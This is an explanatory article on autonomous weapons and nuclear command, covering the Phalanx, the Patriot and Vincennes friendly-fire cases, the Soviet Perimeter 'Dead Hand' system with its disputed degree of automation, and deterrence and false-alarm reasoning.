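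Germany, Britain and the United States also began developing loitering weapons that would attack without human approval, but cancelled them, partly because of cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was also reportedly unwilling to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

### Guns that fire without waiting

A missile flying just above the waves may give a ship's crew less than a minute's warning. The American Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, is a last defence against such missiles. To decide whether an object is a threat, the gun's computer checks whether it is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range that operators can adjust. If several objects qualify, guns of this type generally fire first at the one that poses the most immediate danger.

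The Phalanx also aims by feedback. Its radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer moves the gun to reduce the gap between them.

None of the three checks identifies the object. Many air defence systems send out a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but guns like the Phalanx usually lack this equipment. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of reflective material that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* treated the chaff as a target and fired at it, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

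A commander decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and an operator can stop the gun at any time but in practice has only seconds to notice a mistake. The land version, which protects bases, engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's version can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest this is because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

Some tanks have defences that leave people even less time to intervene. Their sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system fires at it before it arrives. If such a system takes 300 milliseconds to react, it can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. The crew could not approve each shot that quickly. They can only turn the system off, which they should ideally do before friendly soldiers walk beside the tank.

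### How common they became

Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey gives the best picture of these weapons as they stood in 2017. It covered 381 military systems with some autonomous function, and 154 of them used autonomy for at least part of the targeting process. Of those:

- 49 could attack without direct human involvement;
- 50 helped human operators, who made the decision to fire;
- 31 helped operators but might also have been able to fire alone;
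- 24 were surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed.

The survey also found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, although this count appears to include semi-automatic ones. It found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack a target entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli. The numbers are a minimum, since the researchers concentrated on the largest arms producers and left out most guided missiles and torpedoes.

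The ICRC's paper of October 2025 describes military practice in similar terms, though it gives no comparable count. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and other plainly military objects, mostly where there are no civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons and can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits at risk as armed forces build AI into targeting, develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions, and seek autonomous weapons for a wider range of targets and situations. It also warns that deception makes any such weapon less reliable in war than in peacetime, as happened with the noisemakers of 1943.

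Human supervision is therefore the main safeguard on these weapons today. Two well-documented failures show how it can break down.

### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its operators can approve each launch or let it fire automatically while they watch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

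On March 23 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification signal and received no reply. They had about a minute to react, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world when they should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq. The board also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, that the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and that the crew's training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

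The computer applied its rule correctly, because the Tornado's flight path met the criteria. It still misidentified the aircraft, because a friendly aircraft could meet them too. The missing reply should have counted for less than it did because, as Boulanin and Verbruggen point out, these identification systems can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder.

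On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The US military's investigation found that the unit had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. This case is a less certain example of a correctly applied rule, because interference between radars may have given the computer a false track. By some later accounts, the launchers were in automatic mode, and an order meant only to ready them caused them to fire.

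In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Its figures also show why a fairly accurate rule could be dangerous. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false alarms as real targets. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so this is only an illustration. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

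### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airfield. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

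The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar data, displays it to the crew and controls the ship's missiles. Aegis can fire automatically, but people made the decision to fire on the airliner. The Navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed. Aegis's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. The ship probably picked up the military code from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield.

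The investigators attributed the error largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to misinterpret what they saw. The ship had sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

Unlike the Patriot computer that misclassified the Tornado, Aegis had measured the airliner's movements correctly, and the crew of the *Vincennes* decided to attack. A stricter rule for automatic firing would have made no difference, and the ship already had the kind of human control that the Defense Science Board later proposed for the Patriot. Better displays might have helped. The crew had to work out from changing altitude figures whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint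 Chiefs of Staff, recommended making such vital information easier for a captain to see.

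## Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s, when Soviet planners feared that a sudden American strike would destroy the leadership before it could respond. Launch orders normally travel over other military links. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon, includes a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said a decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the country. Perimeter is meant for a war in which those links, or the people in Moscow, have been destroyed.

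Engineers call such a system fail-deadly, because losing communication brings it closer to attacking. The dead man's handle on a train, by contrast, is fail-safe, since the train brakes if the driver collapses and lets go.

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their instruments, but people clearly decided to fire. It is much harder to establish whether anyone would make the final decision with Perimeter. Most of the evidence comes from a few retired Soviet officers and engineers, who contradict one another. A Soviet document from 1985 helps to settle the question for that period. New evidence about a command bunker in the Ural Mountains has also emerged since September 2026.

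### From the preliminary command to the launch

The sequence starts when the country's leaders issue what Soviet officers called the preliminary command, which does not itself launch anything. The nuclear arms researcher Pavel Podvig explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that it lets command posts transmit a real launch order later. The London think tank Chatham House likewise describes it as unlocking the chain of command.

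Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, gave the first detailed public account of the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a *New York Times* article. He wrote that the General Staff, the Soviet military's highest body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally withholds so that lower commanders cannot launch missiles without permission. Once the station has this part, it can order a launch by itself.

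Sources differ on when the leaders would activate the system. According to Podvig, they would normally wait until early-warning radars or satellites had detected incoming missiles, so the system would be active for only minutes before the first explosions. Korobushin said only that they would activate it in a crisis, which can last for weeks. A false signal is more likely to reach the system the longer it stays on.

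Podvig believes the Soviet Union did not plan to retaliate on early warning alone. His website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), explains that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not rely on detecting an attack with two different types of sensor, so it could not build its command system around early warning. Korobushin disagreed, saying that satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before, which was enough time to fire back before the warheads landed. If he was right, Perimeter was a reserve in case the leaders hesitated too long or never received the warning.

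After activation, sensors monitor the ground and air for signs of nuclear explosions. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and a sharp rise in air pressure. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), which draws on research by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, lists seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors. Combining several sensors makes a false alarm less likely, as it did in wartime sea mines. An earthquake, for example, shakes the ground but produces no radiation. When the American interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system by accident, he replied that the system was switched off and did not mention this safeguard.

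The equipment also monitors the links to the General Staff. If these still work, the people who would normally order retaliation are probably alive and can do so themselves. In Thompson's account, the system would shut down if the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. If the links were down, it would pass launch authority to a bunker.

The rule up to this point is short enough to write as a formula. Let A mean that the leaders have activated the system, E that the sensors have registered nuclear explosions, and C that contact with the General Staff survives. Then:

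authority passes to the bunker if A and E and not C.

All three conditions must be true at the same time. A cut cable in peacetime has no effect because A is false, and an explosion near Moscow has no effect while the General Staff is still answering. The rule can still go wrong if one accident satisfies two conditions. For example, an explosion at a communications centre might shake the sensors and cut the lines.

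David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers worked in the bunker, a concrete globe buried deep underground outside Moscow. They had a checklist of the same three conditions, and if all were met, they had the power to launch the retaliation.

The launch order then has to reach missile bases across a country whose telephone lines and radio masts may have been destroyed. Blair described a buried low-frequency antenna that sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carry radio equipment instead of warheads, and they fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting orders directly to the missiles below. Korobushin said that the rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum he gave for the missiles they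 were to launch.

Podvig and Blair, who disagree about much else, agree that the missiles that receive the signal launch without any action by their own crews. A commander at a missile base who thought the order was a mistake would therefore have little chance to stop the launch. Podvig says later versions of the command rockets could also signal mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

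### The test of November 1984

Blair reported in 1993 that the Soviet Union had exercised the whole Perimeter system on November 13, 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that day, launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test.

The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending the "fail deadly" message to the radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a modified SS-20 mobile missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of the SS-18 missile bases in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East.

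If a command rocket flies for about 30 minutes, the SS-18 took off some ten minutes after the flight should have ended. Either the SS-18 did not launch as soon as it received its order, perhaps because the organisers had built in a delay, or the exercise did not follow the wartime timetable. Blair did not comment on the gap.

The test showed that a launch order could travel from a radio station to a rocket, and from the rocket to a missile in its silo, without the usual communications. It provided much less evidence about the decision to launch. Because the test involved no nuclear explosion near the sensors and no loss of the General Staff, the organisers must have simulated those conditions or skipped them. American radar and satellites could track the two missiles, but not what the people at the radio station were doing.

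Perimeter formally entered service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026) by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian opposition figure who founded the Dossier Center, an investigative group. The date is consistent with the flight tests, which ran from 1979 to 1986.

Some Soviet witnesses gave earlier dates. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser on arms policy to the Communist Party's Central Committee, told the BDM interviewers in 1993 that the system was operational in the early 1980s. Korobushin spoke of a system for ordering launches that his side had developed in 1977. January 1985 is the best date for the complete system, and the earlier dates probably refer to parts of it, since its builders did not finish the bunkers, radio stations, sensors and rockets all at once. A tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012) to Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped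 to build Perimeter, says he visited its bunkers in the early 1980s, when the command rockets were still in testing.

### Whether a person decided

According to Blair's article, once the General Staff had activated the system, a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was totally automated. He wrote that the system itself put together the launch order after registering explosions and a break in communications. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists found his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

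Blair based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and he wrote that American officials had corroborated key details. Those officials could certainly have confirmed the missile flights, but they are much less likely to have known the orders given to a few Soviet officers in a bunker.

Yarynich, who was Blair's source according to Khodorkovsky, later corrected this part of the story. Some of the system did work without people, since the rockets transmitted the order and other missiles carried it out automatically. But Yarynich maintained that people in a protected command post made the final decision.

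Hoffman, who also relied on Yarynich and named him in his book, calls these officers a "human firewall". In his account, Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning did not have to choose at once between launching and doing nothing. They could activate Perimeter and leave the decision to the duty officers, who would know within minutes whether nuclear weapons had exploded. This would make Perimeter a form of predelegation, in which leaders authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances.

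Yarynich was in a good position to know. He had served in the first Soviet intercontinental missile division and was on duty during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He then studied command systems at a General Staff think tank and worked on Perimeter in 1984, during the final phase of its development. He came to have grave doubts about the weapons he had spent his career improving, so he had no obvious motive to make them sound safe. But Blair, Hoffman and Thompson all drew on him, so their agreement on many details is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

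Korobushin's testimony suggests otherwise. He told his interviewer that the Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres had been destroyed, and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". As the former head of control systems he should have known, but there are reasons for caution. The interview lasted about an hour, and the published summary comes from notes because the interviewers produced no transcript. He was also arguing with an American, insisting that a US plan to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile. His remark about the button came right after a description of the command rockets, so he may have meant only that missile crews would not have to push one. That reading is uncertain, because he also said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system.

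The interviewers mainly wanted to know what Soviet leaders had intended in the Cold War. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that BDM found several important failures in American analysis, including a tendency to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. Perimeter came up in passing, and the interviewer did not press Korobushin on who was in the bunker.

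Blair's and Yarynich's accounts are closer than they may appear. Even in Blair's, some people had to carry out procedures before a launch, and they could have refused. The two men disagreed about whether the officers had permission to refuse or only the physical ability.

Hoffman's description leaves it unclear whether the officers could refuse to launch. He says they had a checklist, which suggests that they were there to confirm three facts, but also the power to launch, which suggests that they could decline. He told ABC News that people who study the system disagree about what the crew would have done. Some expect that soldiers drilled to follow orders would have launched the rockets without hesitation, while others think they would have stopped to think before starting a nuclear war. None of these accounts quotes the crew's written instructions.

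Podvig thinks that people confuse Perimeter with the Dead Hand. Strictly speaking, Perimeter is the command rockets and the equipment that sends them their orders, and it is only one of many ways to deliver a launch order. People use "Dead Hand" to describe the Soviet Union's general approach to nuclear command, in which several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft, waited for an order from the centre after a preliminary command. Any of them could give the launch order independently if it had lost contact with the leadership and had positive confirmation of an attack.

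On this view, people at a command post give the launch order and Perimeter's rockets only transmit it, so the system itself does not decide to launch. When a reader of Podvig's website suggested in 2006 that the system could respond automatically, Podvig replied that it "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'".

Podvig did not work on the system, and his account rests on documents and on what Russian officers have written, but it explains why the witnesses seem to contradict one another. The rockets and the missiles they launch need no crew, and someone who heard them described could easily assume that the same was true of the command post. The combined evidence makes it likely that in the 1980s a person had to act before the rockets flew. There is no good evidence about how free that person was to choose.

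### The version without a crew

Soviet engineers did design a system that needed no crew. Viktor Surikov, the deputy director of a leading missile institute, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had developed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. It would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. In the formula above, A and E and not C would have led directly to a launch. For the leaders, activating the system would have been the last human act before a nuclear strike, just as laying a mine is the last human act before it explodes.

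Surikov said that the head of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for military industry, approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and nobody ever built the trigger. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that an automatic Dead Hand was in place.

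Either one of the two men was wrong or they were talking about different equipment. General Andrian Danilevich, another of BDM's witnesses, supported Surikov, saying that the military had considered a Dead Hand but thought automatic triggers too dangerous. Katayev agreed with Korobushin that the system was in service and that sensors would trigger it, but added that it was not completely automatic because somebody had to activate it by hand in a crisis. Everyone who describes Perimeter agrees that it had to be activated by hand, so Katayev's answer leaves open whether anyone had to act afterwards.

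The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), citing a book by Podvig, describes a timed version that designers also considered. Once leaders had activated Perimeter, the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The planners dropped the idea because they might not have been able to stop the process.

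The timer was dangerous because it would launch the rockets if no signal arrived, without the positive evidence of an attack (a flash, a tremor or radiation) that Surikov's trigger required. If a leader activated the system, learned that the warning was false and then found that the radio link had failed, the rockets would have launched anyway.

The best evidence that no automatic version was in service is a 1985 Central Committee memorandum, which Podvig discusses in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006). In the memorandum, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the department that supervised the arms industry, complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which top commanders would activate in a crisis. He added in brackets that the Soviet Union should notify its adversary.

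Belyakov wrote this the year Perimeter entered service. A man in his position would probably have known if the military had just put an automatic system on duty, and he would hardly have complained then that such a system was being neglected. Unlike the interviews, the memorandum was written at the time, and Belyakov was not trying to impress foreigners. It does not rule out a change after 1985.

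It is not clear whether Belyakov's proposal was Surikov's design. BDM's analysts concluded that the rejection came after September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff. But Baklanov did not become a Central Committee secretary until 1988. Surikov may have used a title Baklanov received later, but if Baklanov already held it, Akhromeyev rejected the automatic trigger about three years after Belyakov's complaint, and the idea would have remained under consideration for most of the decade.

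### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

For years after the Cold War, outsiders did not know whether Russia had kept the system. In 2009, Hoffman told ABC News that he saw some signs that the Russians had begun to shut down parts of it, while Blair told the network that he believed it was essentially unchanged. Two years later, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was in operation.

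On September 26, 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch published new evidence together with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) concerns a command bunker, called Object 1335 by the Russian military, inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Danwatch had used scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to copy more than two million documents from a public database of military purchases, though the authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to it.

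The documents show that the military bought large quantities of material for the site from 2018 to 2024, including about 20,000 tonnes of steel, according to The Insider. The documents also mention at least 24 underground chambers. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. In 2020 alone, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fittings and 160 ventilation units. Other purchases included earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. Satellite images show large heaps of excavated rock.

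These records leave little doubt that Russia greatly enlarged the bunker, but they do not establish what the equipment inside it does. To determine that, the investigators relied mainly on articles by Russian officers. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2025 a colonel named Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials.

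Danwatch presented all this as a reactivation and reported that military analysts had believed for decades that the bunker was dormant. Podvig, whom the Dossier Center quotes in its story, objected within days. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He thought Russia had modernised one of several reserve command posts, as any country with nuclear weapons might.

The history of the site supports him. The Dossier Center found a photograph of a poster with a chronology of the military unit that runs the bunker. Between 1975 and 1980, according to the translation that Podvig published, planners first proposed a command post that could survive a direct nuclear hit. In 1981 surveyors measured how well the mountain's rock conducted electricity and confirmed that radio signals could pass through it, so the antennas could be buried deep inside. Construction began in 1982 and, according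 to the poster, continues to the present day.

Not every analyst had thought the bunker was dormant. A reader commenting on Podvig's 2006 post quoted a passage in which Blair described the radio stations near Moscow as increasingly vulnerable and wrote that Kosvinsky restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate. "Upgraded" is therefore more accurate than "reactivated", although the equipment that went on duty in 2023 was new if Andreyev is right.

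### The claim that the human step can be bypassed

The most important claim to come out of the investigation is that the new equipment can retaliate automatically. Khalin helped develop the original Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In an article for *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the missile forces, he wrote that Russia's leaders could now retaliate in both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode. In 2026 he wrote that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

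Russian military writers distinguish between "automated" and "automatic" modes. In an automated mode, machines gather information and transmit orders while a person makes the decision. Khodorkovsky explains that in an automatic mode, once the leadership has activated the system and its conditions are met, the sequence can run to the end without a new human decision. This would be the arrangement Akhromeyev reportedly rejected.

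Khalin worked on the system, so his claim is hard to dismiss. But he was praising his own work in a newspaper for veterans, at a time when Russia had good reason to want its enemies to believe that retaliation was certain. His article, as reported, describes what the system can do and doesn't show that Russia's leaders have chosen the automatic mode or plan to use it. A Phalanx gun also has an automatic mode, which its crew may leave off for an entire voyage.

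Podvig doubts that the capability is new. He writes that it existed in the 1980s, because the same conditions could in principle have led to a launch without further human input. This seems to conflict with his flat statement in 2006 that Perimeter had no automatic response. Both statements can be true if the earlier one described how the Soviet Union operated the system and the later one describes what its design allowed. Accounts of Perimeter can therefore differ depending on whether the writer means the equipment or the orders for using it.

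Podvig also questions whether the human step was ever worth much. He argues that a person who always follows the procedure adds little to it. If an officer deep inside a mountain has instructions to turn a key when a red light comes on, an engineer could get the same result by running a wire from the light to the lock. Podvig is more concerned about the earlier stage, when people assess the warning of an attack and decide whether to issue the preliminary command, because computers already do part of that work.

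Khodorkovsky puts more trust in the officer, who can hesitate, doubt the information and check it again. One incident from the 1970s, which Yarynich described in a book, supports his view. The missile forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the command as an error.

Those officers had advantages that Perimeter's crew would lack. They were working on an ordinary day, and the message itself was the only sign of war. The crew in the bunker would get their authority only after the sensors had registered nuclear explosions and the lines to Moscow had gone dead, so there might be nobody left to ask. If the alarm were false, they would have to suspect an error even though every item on their checklist indicated an attack.

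## The case for and against automatic nuclear retaliation

The officers in Perimeter's bunker were there partly to prevent a mistaken launch. A government that replaced them with a direct link from the sensors to the rockets would accept a greater risk of accident. The usual justification is deterrence, since an enemy has less to gain by killing a country's leaders if retaliation will follow anyway.

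### The argument from deterrence

The argument has three premises:

1. Only the expectation of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.
2. An attacker may hope to prevent retaliation by killing the few people who can order it, which strategists call decapitation.
3. A fail-deadly system retaliates even when those people are dead, so killing them no longer protects the attacker.

Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from a strike and to lose L if the victim retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at r. The attack looks worthwhile only if

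G > r × L.

Decapitation appeals to the attacker because it lowers r. A dead hand should raise it again.

The first premise is too strong, since leaders may also hold back out of moral revulsion or fear of losing their allies. The formula also weakens the case, because L, the attacker's loss from retaliation, would be enormous. If the attacker would lose a hundred times what it stood to gain, a chance of retaliation just above 1% would be enough to deter it. An automatic system therefore matters mainly against an enemy who is almost certain that decapitation will prevent retaliation.

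How likely a first strike is to prevent retaliation depends on the country. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry, because a directive President Jimmy Carter signed in 1980 called for plans to strike Soviet command centres. The United States always has missile submarines at sea, which a surprise attack would probably miss, but their crews still need an order to launch. Britain addresses this problem by having each prime minister write letters of last resort, which tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

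One argument for automatic retaliation is that it makes nuclear threats more believable. An old doubt about these threats is that a leader whose country is already in ruins gains nothing by killing millions of the enemy's people, so an attacker might gamble that the leader would not do it. An automatic system removes that choice. There is a little evidence for this argument. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats seemed to gain credibility because humans had less control over them. However, surveys are weak evidence about what a government would do in a real crisis.

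### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the argument to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off without any human decision if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, so no attacker could hope to survive.

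Kahn did not want anybody to build the machine. He accepted that it would be frightening and persuasive, and that it might prevent war more reliably than any other weapon. But if deterrence failed anyway, it would kill far too many people, and nobody could stop it. He thought giving political leaders the switch would not solve the problem, because no country would want a few individuals to have that power over everyone else.

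He also pointed out that if a smaller nuclear power attacked the United States, the machine would kill the Soviet population for an attack their government had not launched.

Perimeter can launch only the weapons that Russia already has, so it is not a doomsday machine in Kahn's sense, but his point about third countries still applies. A flash, a tremor and a rise in radiation indicate that a nuclear weapon has exploded, but not whose it was. The officers in the bunker might not know either, because their lines to Moscow would be dead.

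### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

A threat can deter only an enemy who knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. In a 1985 memorandum, Oleg Belyakov proposed notifying the adversary about a fully automatic system, which suggests that at least one senior official saw a problem with secrecy, but the government made no announcement. Blair published his account almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

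Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, say in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States did learn of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. They give no date or source for this. If they are right, the system deterred decapitation despite the secrecy. American officials confirmed parts of Blair's account, so some of them knew something by 1993, but that does not show that they knew in time to change Soviet calculations.

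Soviet leaders could have had good military reasons for keeping Perimeter secret, since an enemy who knew about its radio stations and command rockets could have targeted those too. But secrecy would have been an odd choice if Perimeter's main purpose was to deter the Americans, because a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists.

### A reason to wait

Perimeter's secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side, as Yarynich told Nicholas Thompson it was. Without an assured way to retaliate later, a leader who waited after an uncertain warning could lose the chance to retaliate. Perimeter eased the pressure to launch immediately because the leader could activate it and wait, and this worked even if the enemy knew nothing about the system.

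Lowther and McGiffin's second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), says Perimeter was meant both to deter attacks on the Soviet leadership and to let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, but notes that experts disagree.

The restraint argument depends on what leaders would otherwise have done. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not plan to retaliate on early warning alone, there was less risk of a hasty launch for Perimeter to reduce. If Korobushin is right that it did, Perimeter gave leaders an alternative to launching on warning, but we have no evidence that they would have taken it. Activating the system is also an easier decision than launching missiles, so leaders might do it more readily, including on bad information, and each activation brings its own risk.

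### Three false alarms

False warnings of attack reached both sides during the Cold War. On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had seen no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

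In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar put false numbers into the counts of approaching missiles sent to command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers recognised the fault, partly because the numbers changed erratically and differed between command posts.

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when satellites indicated the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that it was real were about fifty-fifty.

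None of these errors alone would have launched missiles through a system like Perimeter, because no bomb had exploded and commanders could still talk to one another. The danger would have been that a false warning led leaders to activate the system. An automatic system that fires on warning, before any explosion, would be much more exposed to such mistakes. It would need some equivalent of the officers who telephoned the radar stations in 1979, and of Petrov's doubt that anyone would attack with so few missiles.

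### How errors combine

Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact makes an accidental launch less likely, but by how much depends on whether the two errors have a common cause. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that each time leaders activate the system, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely report nuclear explosions, and a 1 in 100 chance that contact with the General Staff fails for some harmless reason. The chance of both is

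P(false explosion signal) × P(lost contact, given a false explosion signal).

If the errors are independent, the chance of a false signal and lost contact occurring together is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. But if whatever causes the false signal also creates a 1 in 2 chance of losing contact, the combined chance is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. That is fifty times higher, even though the sensors and the communications are each as reliable overall as before.

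A conventional war could easily cause both errors at once, because heavy bombing shakes the ground and cuts cables. Leaders would also be most likely to activate the system during such a war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly greater in a crisis.

Over twenty activations, the chance of at least one false launch order would rise to about 1 in 5,000 if the errors were independent and about 1 in 100 if they were linked. The timed version of Perimeter that Soviet designers considered would have needed only a loss of contact to launch, so its risk would have been 1 in 100 for every activation.

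Similar arithmetic can include the benefit of waiting. Suppose that leaders receive a convincing false warning in one crisis out of 100, and that without a dead hand they would fire on it one time in 10. If having the system reduces that to one time in 20, it prevents a mistaken launch in

1/100 × (1/10 − 1/20) = 1/2,000

of all crises. With one activation per crisis, the benefit exactly cancels the risk if the errors are linked as above. If they are independent, the benefit is fifty times the risk. A crew that sometimes refused a false order would improve the result in either case, though it might also refuse a real one. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an engineer could honestly defend such a system and another could honestly oppose it.

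### The American alternative

The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders mainly by giving more people the authority to order nuclear retaliation. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the first instructions for this predelegation in the late 1950s. According to Blair, American commanders could use the authority in conditions much like those that would trigger the Soviet system: signs of nuclear explosions on American soil and a loss of communications with the national authorities. He wrote that variants of this arrangement existed until at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect.

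From 1961 to 1990, the US Air Force kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, flying at all times with a general on board who could take over command.

The United States also had command rockets. Under the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which used Minuteman missiles from 1967 until 1991, a few missiles in Missouri carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. A crew would record a launch order, and the rocket would broadcast it from space to bombers, submarines and missile bases. The crews who heard it still had to check that the order was genuine and then carry it out, whereas the signal from a Soviet command rocket launched the missiles directly.

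The Soviet arrangement was more cautious in one respect, because its reserve command posts normally received their authority only after the leaders had issued a preliminary command in a crisis, whereas American commanders had standing instructions. Predelegation is also dangerous because each additional person with launch authority could misjudge the situation or act without good reason. Blair wanted to revoke predelegation, take all nuclear forces off alert and store warheads apart from their missiles.

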